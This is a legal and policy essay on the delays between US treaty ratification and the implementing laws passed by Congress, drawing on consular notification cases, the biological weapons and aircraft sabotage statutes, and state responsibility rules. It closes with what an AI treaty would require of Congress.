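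In *Message to the Senate Transmitting the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations*, Nixon (1969) asked on 5 May for early and favorable action on the treaty. The Senate consented on 22 October, and the treaty took effect for the United States on 24 December. The country also joined the treaty's Optional Protocol, under which parties can take disputes about the treaty to the International Court of Justice.

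The State Department's legal adviser told the Foreign Relations Committee that the convention was entirely self-executing, meaning courts could apply it directly, and did "not require any implementing or complementing legislation". He added that it would not override federal or state law any more than earlier consular treaties had. The committee accepted this, and the first reason its report gave for approval was that the convention "does not change or affect present U.S. laws or practice".

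This advice was reasonable as far as federal officers were concerned. In 1967, the Justice Department had issued regulations to carry out older treaties with individual countries. The regulations require a federal officer who arrests a foreigner to tell him that his consul will be told of the arrest unless he objects, and to report his wishes to the nearest federal prosecutor. Immigration officers must also tell detained foreigners of their right to contact their consulates. The Congressional Research Service noted that the regulations predated the treaty but met its requirements.

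State and local police, however, make most arrests in the United States. The regulations did not apply to them, although the treaty did.

### Why local police did not carry out the duty

The Constitution makes treaties binding on the states, so from December 1969 a sheriff's deputy who arrested a Mexican citizen had a legal duty under Article 36 to tell the detainee that he could have his consulate notified. But no federal law required the deputy's department to train him to do this, check whether he had, or discipline him if he had not. In 2004, the Congressional Research Service found that no federal law or regulation yet compelled local officers to give this information, and it suggested concern about federal power over the states as a possible reason.

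The State Department relied on persuasion, sending state and local agencies manuals and pocket cards and offering training. The American government told the International Court of Justice that it had distributed more than 400,000 of the cards. In its 1998 instructions, the department stated that the duty of consular notification applied to local officials. In 2003 the government told the court that some states had followed the department's recommendation to add consular notification to their booking procedures, while others had not. A few had added it to their Miranda warnings.

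Police give those warnings reliably because courts exclude confessions obtained without them. American courts did not create a similar incentive for Article 36. Some held that individuals could not enforce the article, while others allowed it only if the violation had harmed the person's defense. They almost always refused to exclude evidence or dismiss charges, reasoning that consular notification was not a constitutional right like the right to a lawyer. The State Department supported the narrow view and said the only remedies were diplomatic and political ones between countries. In *Sanchez-Llamas v. Oregon* (2006), the Supreme Court confirmed that a violation does not require courts to exclude a suspect's statements to the police.

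A further obstacle is the rule of procedural default. A defendant who does not object in state court at the proper time usually loses the right to do so later. Many defense lawyers had never heard of Article 36, and neither had their clients, because the police had not told them. A prisoner could therefore lose his claim because he did not know about a right that the treaty required the police to tell him about.

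In 1996 Congress made this harder to correct by passing the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which limited the power of federal courts to hold hearings on facts that a prisoner had not developed in state court. Because the act came later than the convention, it overrode any right to such a hearing that the convention might have given. The legal adviser in 1969 could not have foreseen the act, but a statute carrying out Article 36 would have given Congress a reason to consider the treaty when it changed the rules for appeals.

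### Breard, LaGrand and Avena

Virginia sentenced Angel Breard, a citizen of Paraguay, to death for murder and attempted rape. No one had told him that he could have the Paraguayan consulate informed of his arrest. He first raised the violation in federal court, which rejected the claim because he had not raised it in state court. On 3 April 1998, Paraguay sued the United States in the International Court of Justice. Six days later, the court told the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution while the case was pending.

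Secretary of State Madeleine Albright asked the governor of Virginia to postpone the execution. The Supreme Court refused to stop it, and Virginia executed Breard on 14 April. The justices held that the convention left ordinary American procedural rules in place. They also doubted that notification would have changed the verdict, since the evidence of guilt was overwhelming and an American lawyer could explain American law better than a consul. That argument is fair about the verdict but less persuasive about the sentence, because a consul might have found evidence in Paraguay that bore on it. Paraguay withdrew its case in November, so the international court never ruled on it.

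In the LaGrand case, Arizona sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death for a murder during an attempted bank robbery. The United States did not dispute that officials had failed to tell them of their consular rights before sentencing. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. Germany sued on 2 March, the day before Walter was due to be executed, and the international court again issued an urgent order to postpone the execution. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the order, and Arizona executed Walter on schedule.

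Germany continued its case and won in June 2001. The International Court of Justice held that Article 36 gives rights to individuals as well as governments, which many American courts had denied. It found that the United States had violated the article by applying procedural default to the brothers, because the rule had stopped courts from considering the effect of the failure to notify them. It also held that its urgent orders are legally binding. If the United States failed to notify other Germans and then gave them severe sentences, it would have to review their convictions and sentences. But the court did not require the United States to pass a statute, because it accepted the State Department's training program as sufficient assurance that the government was trying to prevent further violations.

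Mexico brought a much larger case, covering 52 Mexicans on death row in nine states and named after one of them, Carlos Avena. On 31 March 2004, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had failed to inform 51 of them of their rights, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008) records. The international court held that these prisoners were entitled to have their convictions and sentences reviewed and reconsidered, even if they had raised the issue too late under American rules.

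The court refused Mexico's request to annul the convictions and sentences. The United States could choose how to carry out the reviews, as long as someone examined whether the violation had harmed the prisoner. The court thought judges should do this and that the existing process for asking a governor for clemency was not enough by itself. It also rejected Mexico's argument that police must always give the information before questioning. Police must give it once they realize the person is a foreigner, or have grounds to think he probably is.

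Oklahoma showed that a state could respond without a federal statute. In May 2004, its governor commuted the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, one of the 51, to life in prison, partly because of the judgment. Texas, which held more of the 51 than any state except California, refused to give its prisoners the reviews.

President George W. Bush tried to settle the matter himself with a memorandum of 28 February 2005 directing state courts to carry out the Avena judgment. On 7 March, the United States notified the United Nations that it was withdrawing from the Optional Protocol, which it had used to sue Iran after Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The withdrawal prevented other countries from using the protocol to bring new cases like Mexico's, but it did not release the United States from Article 36 or the Avena judgment.

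José Medellín, one of the 51, asked the courts to enforce the judgment. In 2008, however, the U.S. Supreme Court held that neither the judgment nor the President's memorandum was federal law that Texas had to obey. Congress could have made the judgment enforceable by passing a statute.

### The bills of 2008 and 2011

Representatives Howard Berman and Zoe Lofgren introduced the Avena Case Implementation Act on 14 July 2008, three weeks before Texas planned to execute Medellín. The bill would have let foreigners sue over violations of Article 36 and allowed a court to set aside a conviction or sentence if necessary to repair the harm. The House Judiciary Committee did not act on it, and Texas executed Medellín on 5 August. Mexico had meanwhile obtained another order from the International Court of Justice to stop the execution, and in January 2009 the court ruled unanimously that the United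 States had violated that order.

Senator Patrick Leahy's Consular Notification Compliance Act of June 2011 was more limited. A foreigner already under a death sentence could have asked a federal court to review his case, but he would have had to show that the violation had harmed him. The bill also would have required federal, state and local officers to tell foreigners of their right without delay, an instruction that no federal statute had given local police since 1969.

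Texas had scheduled the execution of Humberto Leal García, another of the 51, for 7 July. The Obama administration asked the Supreme Court to postpone it so that Congress could consider Leahy's bill. The court refused by 5 votes to 4, observing that Congress had had years to act. The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on 27 July, but the bill never reached the Senate floor.

No vote on either bill shows exactly why it failed. The most likely reason is that the first people the bills would have helped were convicted murderers. Leal had raped and killed a 16-year-old girl, and any senator who supported the review could expect opponents to call it another appeal for men like him. Texas officials also objected to federal interference in cases their courts had finished. Supporters could point to Americans arrested abroad, who depend on the same treaty, but most of those people did not yet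 know they would need it. Timing also hurt the 2008 bill, because Congress had only a few working weeks left before the elections.

Texas executed four more of the 51 between 2014 and 2018, making six in all.

A bill covering only future arrests might have attracted less opposition, but it would have faced the rule that Congress cannot order state and local officers to carry out a federal program. The Congressional Research Service considered it unsettled whether Congress has more power when carrying out a treaty, and suggested less direct ways to secure state compliance. Congress could have attached conditions to federal money, as it later did for the child support convention.

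### Partial repairs

The most recent national change applies only in federal courts. Since 1 December 2014, the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure have required judges to tell defendants at their first court appearance that a foreigner may ask the government to notify his consulate. A defendant therefore hears about the right even if the arresting officer forgot to mention it, but he may have answered police questions by then. The committee that wrote the rule also said it was not deciding whether Article 36 gives individuals rights that courts can enforce.

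Some states have passed their own consular notification laws. A 1999 California law requires officers to tell foreigners whom they book or hold for more than two hours that they may contact their consulate. It also required police agencies to add the rule to their training manuals. Florida law, by contrast, provides that failure to notify a consulate is no defense to a criminal charge and no reason to release the prisoner. The protection arrested foreigners receive therefore depends partly on the state, even though the United States owes other countries the same duty everywhere.

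The duty also applies to immigration detention, where federal officers have had written rules for decades. In September 2025, immigration officers detained more than 300 South Koreans at a battery plant under construction in Georgia, and South Korean consular officials met with detainees within days. The raid was immediately major news in South Korea, so it is weak evidence of how well officers inform a foreigner arrested alone.

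For everyone else, the State Department's manual and training remain the main national measures. They can work well with a police department that wants to comply, but they give the State Department no way to correct one that ignores them. The federal government is still responsible to the other country when that happens.

### Biological weapons: a bill, then a claim that none was necessary

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop, make, acquire or keep germs and toxins for hostile purposes. Article IV requires each government to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent these activities within its territory. The Senate consented in December 1974, and the treaty took effect for the United States on 26 March 1975. Federal law did not make it a crime for a private American to build a biological weapon until 22 May 1990.

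The Nixon administration had expected to need such a law. Robert Kastenmeier, the sponsor of the House bill, described the earlier attempts to pass one in a House debate printed in the Congressional Record (1990). The executive branch first sought a statute in 1973, but Congress did not consider that bill because the United States had not yet ratified the treaty. The Senate had delayed the treaty during a separate dispute over whether the Geneva Protocol on poison gas also banned tear gas and herbicides. The executive branch tried again in 1980, but the congressional session ended before either chamber acted.

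The Reagan administration then took a different position, arguing that existing laws already controlled some of the private activities the treaty covered. It cited laws on arms exports, other exports, hazardous cargo, toxic substances, public health and pesticides. Peter Rodino, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, introduced implementing bills in the Congresses of 1979–80, 1985–86 and 1987–88, but none became law.

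Kastenmeier replied that those laws did not cover all the germs and toxins in the treaty and were not designed to eliminate the ones with no peaceful use. He was right about the main weakness, because an export law can stop someone from shipping anthrax abroad and a transport law can require them to pack it safely, but neither forbids growing it in the United States for an attack.

The treaty's wording left some room for argument because Article IV sets no deadline and requires only "necessary" measures. Herb Kohl, the Wisconsin senator who sponsored the Senate bill, wrote in a letter to supporters (Kohl (1989)) that many observers and several countries read it as requiring domestic laws, which implies that others did not. But if existing law did not prohibit private weapons at all, the United States does not seem to have taken every measure necessary to prohibit them.

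In 1984, when the United States still had no biological weapons statute, members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella on restaurant salad bars, and 751 people fell ill. Federal prosecutors used existing law to charge two of the commune's leaders with tampering with consumer products, and both pleaded guilty. The prosecutors would have had more difficulty if agents had found the bacteria before anyone used them.

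George H.W. Bush's administration dropped the claim that existing law was sufficient. The Senate passed Kohl's bill by unanimous consent on 21 November 1989, the first time either chamber had approved such a law. The administration told the House that it supported the House version (Bush, 1990, *Statement of Administration Policy*). Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, testified that the bill would fulfill the country's obligation under Article IV without threatening peaceful research or commerce (House Judiciary Committee, 1990, *Biological Weapons Act of 1989; Inter-American Convention on International Commercial Arbitration*). No one spoke against the House bill in a short debate on 8 May 1990, and two weeks later Bush signed Kohl's identical bill. He said in his signing statement that it would "add teeth" to the effort to eliminate biological weapons (George H.W. Bush Library, 1990).

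The *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* (1990) made it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop, make, acquire or possess a germ or toxin for use as a weapon, or to help a foreign country do so. The law covered Americans abroad as well as people in the United States. It let the Attorney General seize germs and toxins that had no apparent peaceful purpose.

That seizure power did not make possession a crime. The treaty bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but under the 1990 act a prosecutor had to prove that the owner meant to use them as a weapon. In 1995, an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria by mail. Prosecutors charged him with fraud for deceiving the supplier, because having the bacteria was legal. Congress made unjustified possession a crime in October 2001, more than 26 years after the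 treaty took effect for the United States.

### Aircraft sabotage: a gap that officials acknowledged

The Montreal Convention of 1971 covers bombs on aircraft, attacks on passengers and damage to airports' navigation equipment. A party that finds an offender in its territory must either extradite him or be able to prosecute him, even if he attacked another country's aircraft elsewhere. The United States ratified the convention in November 1972, and it took effect in January 1973.

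Federal law already punished people who destroyed American airliners, but it did not provide jurisdiction over some attacks abroad on the aircraft or navigation equipment of other parties. If a man had bombed an Italian airliner in Rome and then fled to New York, American officials might have had no suitable charge to bring against him.

By 1983 the executive branch openly accepted that it needed a statute. *Draft Omnibus Bill Re: Terrorism*, a memorandum by Roberts (1983), a White House lawyer who later wrote the *Medellín* opinion as Chief Justice, has attached to it a draft letter from the Justice Department to the Speaker of the House. In it, the department stated that the new bill would fulfill an obligation the country had accepted "by ratifying the treaty over a decade ago". In a separate letter to the White House budget office, the department mentioned several earlier bills on which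 it and the State Department had basically agreed. A member of the House had introduced one of them in the 1981–82 Congress at the State Department's request, but it had not become law. A broader terrorism bill held by the Office of Justice Programs, part of the Justice Department, also had sections on the Montreal Convention and aircraft sabotage.

The 1983 draft bill also covered the convention on hostage-taking. The United States was not yet a party to that convention, so it was in breach only for lacking a law on aircraft sabotage.

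President Reagan asked Congress for both laws on 26 April 1984. In his message (Reagan Library, 1984), he called the aircraft legislation "long-overdue" and warned that the gap sent a false signal to terrorists. He noted that Congress had passed laws for two earlier aviation treaties but not for this one. Congress included the Aircraft Sabotage Act in the large crime law that he signed on 12 October.

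Prosecutors soon had a case of the kind the treaty covered. In June 1985, Fawaz Yunis and other gunmen seized a Jordanian airliner in Beirut and blew it up after releasing the passengers, who included Americans. American agents arrested Yunis in 1987. Prosecutors charged him with crimes that included damaging the aircraft and placing a bomb on it, charges they could not have brought in an American court before the 1984 act. The jury acquitted him of those charges but convicted him of hostage-taking, air piracy and conspiracy.

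### A late statute and a mistaken judgment

The aircraft sabotage treaty is the clearer example of a late statute. The State and Justice Departments agreed that the country needed a law, but Congress did not pass one until nearly 12 years after the treaty took effect. The United States could have avoided the breach by holding back its instrument of ratification, but it would then have stayed out of the treaty until 1984 if Congress had moved no faster. Congress was not solely responsible for the delay, because the only earlier bill on the treaty that the Justice Department named to the budget office dates from about nine years after ratification.

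In the consular case, delaying ratification until a statute passed would not have helped, because officials thought no statute was needed. They compared Article 36 with federal regulations and earlier treaties and found no conflict. They called the convention self-executing, meaning that courts could apply it without a statute, but the police were the first who had to carry out the duty. Officials do not appear to have asked how thousands of police departments would learn of that duty or what would happen if they ignored it.

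The legal adviser's statement is defensible. A treaty can be self-executing and still need money, training and supervision, and a good program might have provided all three without a new statute. Nor would a statute have guaranteed compliance, since staff in a busy jail can fail to follow California's law. The committee's belief that the treaty would not change American practice is harder to defend, because it required local police to be telling foreigners of their right already, and the later cases show that many were not.

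Both errors delayed the statute for the Biological Weapons Convention. Congress did not act on the bills that the executive branch wanted in 1973 and 1980, and the Reagan administration then thought existing law was enough. Once a new administration supported a bill, both chambers passed it within about a year of Kohl introducing it. That suggests the Reagan administration's position mattered more in the 1980s than opposition in Congress, although members may also have paid more attention after Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran.

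A mistaken judgment can also take much longer to discover. The Justice Department could find the gap in aircraft law by reading the treaty beside the criminal code. But the failures to notify consulates were spread over many local arrests, and the arrested foreigners, who had the strongest reason to complain, did not know they had a right to consular notification. Paraguay brought the first case over these failures to the International Court of Justice in 1998, more than 28 years after the treaty took effect for the United States.

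## What a breach costs and how a gap can be bridged

If the United States misses a treaty deadline because it lacks the necessary statute, the other parties have a legal claim against it, whether Congress, a federal agency or a state legislature caused the delay. The general rules for such claims are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), 59 articles by the International Law Commission, the United Nations' expert body on international law. The General Assembly commended the articles to governments in December 2001 without deciding on their future adoption (Bodansky and Crook, *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles*). They are not a treaty, but international courts apply many of them as customary law.

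### Responsibility for a missing statute

Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility attributes to a state the conduct of its legislative, executive and judicial bodies, both national and local. Omissions count as conduct, so if a House committee never schedules the bill to carry out a treaty, the United States has failed to act. A federal government is responsible for its states' conduct even if its constitution gives it no power to make them comply. The United States benefited from this rule in the 1870s, when an arbitrator ordered Colombia to pay for the seizure of the American steamer Montijo in Panama, then a Colombian state. The rule worked against the United States in the LaGrand and Avena cases.

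Whether the lack of a statute is itself a breach depends on the treaty. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to pass criminal laws, so a party without them is in breach even if no one in its territory handles a chemical weapon. The Commonwealth, an association of mostly former British territories, says in its notes on an implementing act that the act's main section copies the treaty's ban almost word for word to meet this duty. The consular convention requires no particular statute, so the United States breaches Article 36 only when officers arrest a foreigner and fail to inform him of his rights under it.

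International law excuses some breaches, but not those caused by a slow legislature. Force majeure covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes performance materially impossible. Congress is part of the state, and a President who ratifies before a bill passes can foresee that the bill may fail. Necessity applies only if breaking the obligation is the sole way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. A state cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the situation.

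### What other countries can demand

A state in breach must still perform the duty, end the breach, promise not to repeat it if circumstances require, and make full reparation for any injury. Reparation can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying for financial damage, or giving "satisfaction", such as an acknowledgement or an apology. Delivering a late report usually settles most of these obligations, because other governments could seldom prove a financial loss. Harm to individuals is harder to repair. In the LaGrand case, the United States apologized to Germany, but the International Court of Justice held that an apology was not enough when officials had failed to inform foreigners of their rights and those foreigners then received severe sentences.

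Under Article 48, any party can demand an end to the breach if the treaty protects a common interest, as a disarmament treaty does. An injured state can also take countermeasures, temporarily withholding something it owes the other country to induce it to comply. It must normally ask for compliance and offer to negotiate first. Its countermeasures must be in proportion to the injury, must not involve force, and must end when the other country complies. The commission left open whether states that were not themselves injured may take countermeasures.

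The United States has used this remedy itself. In 1978, France refused to let Pan Am passengers change to a smaller plane in London on the way to Paris. American officials prepared to bar some Air France flights to Los Angeles, and an arbitration tribunal later found this response not clearly disproportionate.

Countermeasures are less useful against a country that is late with its reports to an inspection body. Other governments could hardly withhold their own reports from the United States alone, because the reports go to a body that serves every party. While the United States was in breach of the chemical treaty, the main practical response was to move inspections to other countries.

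### Suspending the treaty for a material breach

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a stronger response to a material breach, which it defines as an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the other party may suspend or end it. If it has more, the other parties may do so by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state. Any other party may suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every party's position, as secret rearmament would under a disarmament treaty. The article does not override a treaty's own rules on breach, and it does not let parties suspend humanitarian protections for individuals.

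A late statute seldom gives other countries grounds to suspend or end a treaty under Article 60. A government that keeps asking its legislature for a bill is not repudiating the treaty, and the missing law often concerns a supporting duty rather than the central promise. In the Chemical Weapons Convention, the central promise is "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce or keep chemical weapons (Irish Treaty Series, 2000). The United States produced none while its industry declarations, a supporting duty, were late.

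The definition nevertheless leaves room for argument, because it depends on how important the provision is and does not mention how badly a party violated it. Inspectors need declarations to choose which plants to visit, so a critic could call the reporting rules essential and a three-year failure to report a material breach. The Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law avoids this result by requiring a "significant" violation, but that word is not in Article 60 and some scholars reject the requirement.

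Governments have been lenient with parties that admit a failure and keep working to correct it. The chemical treaty banned the weapons immediately and set a timetable for destroying existing ones, but both the United States and Russia missed the final deadline of April 2012. In December 2011 the parties had agreed, over Iran's objection, that the two countries would finish the work under additional reporting requirements. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2017) calls this arrangement an informal noncompliance procedure. Since the parties accepted years of delay in destroying weapons, they were unlikely to suspend the treaty over late paperwork from chemical companies.

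A gap could become a material breach if the government stopped trying to close it, or if the treaty could not work without the missing law. Suppose a treaty's main duty is to license a dangerous activity, and the country where most of that activity takes place has no licensing law. The other parties would be restricting their own companies while companies in that country operated without restriction. Refusing inspections for years could also amount to a material breach. In 2002, the United Nations Security Council warned Iraq that false declarations combined with a failure to cooperate would be a further "material breach" of its disarmament obligations. Those obligations came from Council resolutions rather than a treaty, and the Council suspected Iraq of hiding weapons, but the warning shows that declarations can matter as much as the ban they support.

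### Whether to wait

The legal penalties for passing the statute late are usually mild, so the argument for waiting to ratify depends more on reliability and on the role of the House. A country that waits can comply from the first day without relying on its partners' patience. The House can reject the bill, or insist on changes, without putting the country in breach.

But waiting makes things harder for the other countries. They have to plan without knowing whether or when the United States will join, and it may use the delay to ask for better terms. *Delayed Ratification, TPP, and the United States* (Gibson 2016) describes a trade agreement with South Korea that was signed in 2007 and not approved by Congress until four years later. Congress approved it only after the two governments had made new agreements that helped American carmakers. Gibson also cites the trade agreement with Central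 America and the Dominican Republic, signed in 2004 and fully in force in 2009, but that is weaker evidence of American delay because Congress approved it in 2005 and Costa Rica was the last country to bring it into force.

Sometimes a treaty cannot take effect for any country unless the United States joins. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among 12 countries, required ratification by countries with 85 percent of the group's combined economic output, and the United States alone produced more than half. After President Trump withdrew in January 2017, the other 11 had to negotiate a new agreement, which took effect at the end of 2018 with 22 of the original provisions suspended. The withdrawal was a political decision, so it does not show that waiting for a statute caused the failure, but it does show the risk partners take when they make a treaty's start depend on the United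 States.

The United States can reduce these harms by following a treaty before joining it. Gibson notes that the country already follows much of the Law of the Sea Convention, which it has not joined. This works only for duties the government can perform with its existing powers.

The United States loses little by waiting a year or two to ratify an ordinary treaty that it can join at any time, and it avoids a foreseeable breach. Waiting is harder to justify if the first meeting will settle important rules, if other countries cannot begin without the United States, or if the bill has no realistic chance of passing. In the last case, though, ratifying first would put the country in breach indefinitely.

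### Does a breach put pressure on Congress?

The cases described so far offer little support for the argument that a breach after early ratification would push Congress to act. When the United States ratified first, Congress passed the statute between 18 months and 15 years later, except for consular notification, where it never passed one. When the executive branch waited for a statute before ratifying, the shortest time from the Senate's consent to the statute was one month. The longest wait is for the Basel Convention, which still has no statute after 34 years.

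The cases are too few and too different for a fair test, but they show that a breach alone does not guarantee quick action.

Trade disputes suggest that Congress is more likely to correct a breach when it costs American businesses money. The World Trade Organization ruled in 2000 that a tax break for American exporters broke its rules. Congress replaced it with another version, and the organization ruled against that too. In March 2004 the European Union began charging extra tariffs on American goods and raised them every month, and that October Congress voted to repeal the tax break. Also in 2000, the organization ruled against an American law that lets many bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying for it. The United States paid $3.3 million to settle the European claim for three years, and Congress has still not changed the law.

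The tariffs increased and hurt exporters in many congressional districts, whereas the music payment was small and came from public funds. Neither dispute is an exact parallel, because both concerned existing laws that conflicted with trade rules and Congress was not being asked to create a new system of inspections. But a late data declaration is closer to the music dispute, since few voters would notice its effects. Early ratification is therefore a poor way to get a bill through Congress unless other countries can impose a penalty that companies or voters will feel.

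### Countries where the government controls the legislature

The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia also usually pass any necessary statute before they ratify. In all three, the executive makes treaties, and a treaty does not change domestic law by itself. The Parliament of Australia's *Practices in other Federations* explains that Canadian law does not require Canada's Parliament to approve a treaty before ratification, but does require legislation if carrying out the treaty would change the law.

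Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom each passed a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention at least a year before the treaty took effect in April 1997. The American bill had not passed either chamber by then. Australia enacted its statute in February 1994, little more than a year after the treaty opened for signature, and ratified that May. The act, as published by the Australian Government (1994), already provided for permits, inspection procedures and penalties for interfering with monitoring equipment. Canada passed its statute and ratified in 1995, and the United Kingdom did both in the spring of 1996.

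The main reason is probably that the Prime Minister's party usually controls the lower house. The ministers who negotiate the treaty can also schedule the bill and expect their party's members to vote for it. An American President cannot schedule a vote in either chamber, and the other party may control one or both.

But a government with a majority can still neglect a bill. In 2004 the United Kingdom announced that it would join a 1954 convention on protecting cultural property in war. Few people opposed the bill to carry out the convention, but successive governments gave other bills priority, and Parliament did not pass it until 2017.

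Canada's provinces create a problem like the one the United States had with child support. In the Labour Conventions case of 1937, Canada's highest court at the time held that the national parliament could not use a treaty to legislate on subjects that belonged to the provinces. The Australian committee noted that critics had attacked this decision and that courts might not apply it the same way today.

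Some treaties solve this by letting a federation join for only part of its territory. Under Article 45 of the Hague adoption convention, a country whose regions have different laws may apply the convention in only some of those regions. Canada began with five provinces and added others later. The child support convention has a similar clause, but the United States waited until every state was ready. Starting with the states that were ready would have helped some parents sooner, but rights would have differed from state to state.

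### Treaty clauses that allow more time

Negotiators can also write the treaty so that its duties begin later. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, takes effect 180 days after 44 named countries have ratified it. President Clinton explained in a message in the Congressional Record (1997) that the treaty also could not take effect within two years of opening for signature. He promised to send the Senate any implementing legislation separately. The delay would have given Congress time to pass that legislation, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Thirty years after it opened for signature, the treaty is still not in force because several of the 44 countries, including the United States, have not ratified it.

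A delay that runs from each country's own deposit is more useful to a country joining late. Under Article 17 of the Mine Ban Convention of 1997, which the United States has not joined, the treaty binds such a country on the first day of the sixth month after its deposit. That could be enough time to finish regulations if the statute has already passed, but American agencies took 14 months after the statute to complete the chemical weapons rules. Once the President deposits the instrument, the date is fixed even if Congress or the agencies fall behind.

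Another method is to bring the treaty into force only after the parties say they are ready, as under the Additional Protocol. Article 24.5 of the trade agreement with South Korea put the agreement into force 60 days after the two governments exchanged written notices that they had completed their legal procedures, or on another date they agreed. Each country could examine the other's new laws before sending its notice. This clause prevents a breach caused by a late statute, but it sets no deadline, so either government can postpone the treaty indefinitely. In a treaty with many parties, each country's membership could begin on its own notice without delaying the others, but a country that was not ready could miss the early decisions.

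A treaty can also take effect at once but phase in its hardest duties. Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention gave parties two years to begin destroying their weapons and ten years to finish. For the United States, however, the longest deadline applied to work the Army had already begun, while the industry declarations, which needed a new statute, were due in 30 days. Negotiators can avoid this mismatch by giving the later dates to duties that depend on new laws. They still have to guess how long legislatures will take, and a country that misses the later date is still in breach.

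### Joining with existing powers

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets countries apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty says so or the negotiating countries agree. In July 1994 the United States signed an agreement that revised the deep-sea mining rules of the Law of the Sea Convention. Its Article 7 let countries apply the agreement provisionally "in accordance with their national or internal laws and regulations". The United States could therefore join the new International Seabed Authority as a provisional member without passing a statute. Its membership ended in November 1998, when the agreement's time limit expired and the Senate had still not consented.

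Provisional application can secure a state a seat at the early meetings, but it does not give the government any legal power it lacks. The Council of Europe's *Expression of Consent by States to be Bound by a Treaty* (2001) distinguishes legal systems that generally permit it, those that subject it to domestic rules, and those that generally exclude it. In the United States, senators could object if a President used it to take on duties that would normally need their consent.

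A clause that limits provisional application to what existing law allows also needs careful drafting. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, applies provisionally only where this is "not inconsistent with" a signatory's constitution, laws or regulations. Russia signed the treaty but never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal still ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, rejecting its argument that the treaty's arbitration clause conflicted with Russian law. A government that wants to apply only some articles provisionally would be safer listing them.

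If the gap is small and likely to be permanent, a reservation can narrow the obligation so that existing law satisfies it. When the United States joined the United Nations convention on organized crime in 2005, it made a reservation for rare, purely local offenses that federal and state law might not fully cover. This avoided a dispute with the states over a few unlikely cases. But a reservation gives the other parties less than the full treaty would, and some treaties restrict reservations. The test-ban treaty and the chemical weapons treaty both forbid reservations to their articles. An understanding does less than a reservation, since it can clarify an ambiguous duty but cannot remove a clear one.

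The executive branch may also find that older statutes already give it the power it needs. The United States joined the Minamata Convention on mercury in November 2013 through an executive agreement, without a Senate vote or a new statute, because the executive branch concluded that existing laws were enough. Article 30 of the convention encourages each country to report its implementing measures when it joins.

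Existing powers can also fill the gap until Congress acts, though that may take years. The main statute on civilian exports lapsed in August 2001, and Presidents kept the export rules in force under an emergency powers law until Congress passed a replacement in 2018. Using an old statute for a new purpose carries a legal risk. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance. If a court struck down rules issued this way, the treaty would still bind the United States.

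### One bill for both decisions

Congress can avoid a gap between approving an agreement and passing the law to carry it out by doing both in one bill. In *19 USC 3003*, Congress "approves the accession" of the United States to a customs convention that sets up a common system for classifying traded goods, and authorizes the President to accept the final text. Article 3 of the convention requires each party's tariff schedule to match that system from the day the convention binds that party. The same act of Congress, passed in 1988, gave the United States a new tariff schedule based on the system, so the country could comply as soon as it joined.

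Congress handles trade agreements in the same way. For the agreement with South Korea, it also used special procedures that barred amendments and guaranteed a vote in each chamber, so neither a hold nor a filibuster could stop the bill. The law providing those procedures expired for new agreements in 2021. Without them, a bill approving an agreement would usually need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, fewer than the 67 a treaty needs if every senator votes. But the bill must also pass the House.

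Germany combines the two decisions for many treaties. According to the Australian committee, when a treaty would require a change in federal law, the German parliament passes a law that both approves the treaty and determines its effect in domestic courts. Some treaties still need further legislation, and objections from the German states delayed ratification of the Convention against Torture.

In the United States, the main objection to approving an agreement by ordinary statute is constitutional. Lawyers disagree about whether a statute can always replace a treaty, and senators have long defended the two-thirds vote that treaties require. Congress has used statutes this way outside trade. In 1972 it approved the interim agreement limiting American and Soviet nuclear missiles by joint resolution, which needs only a majority in each chamber. But a President who chose this method mainly because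 he lacked 67 senators could lose some of the votes he needed for the bill. Even if the bill passed, agencies would still have to write any regulations it required.

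## What an AI treaty would need from Congress

An AI treaty could need a long statute from Congress or none at all, depending on what it requires of private companies. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the United States signed in September 2024, lets each government choose how to deal with the private sector. A November 2025 draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban large training runs, require inspection of AI chips and outlaw some research. The researchers concede that the political will for it does not exist, but the draft is still a useful test of American law because it contains most of the duties that a strict treaty could impose.

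### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires each party to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must guard against discrimination, protect personal data, assess the risks of AI systems and give people a way to complain if a system violates their rights. The United States is not a member of the Council, a human rights organization of 46 countries, but took part in the negotiations as an observer.

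Governments must apply these rules to their own agencies and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 requires a party only to address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. A party declares when it signs or ratifies whether it will apply the treaty's principles to those companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it may change its choice at any time. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty's origin in the Council of Europe affected how it covers public authorities and private companies.

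The convention does not cover national defense, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes most research on systems not yet available for use, so it would hardly affect the training of new models.

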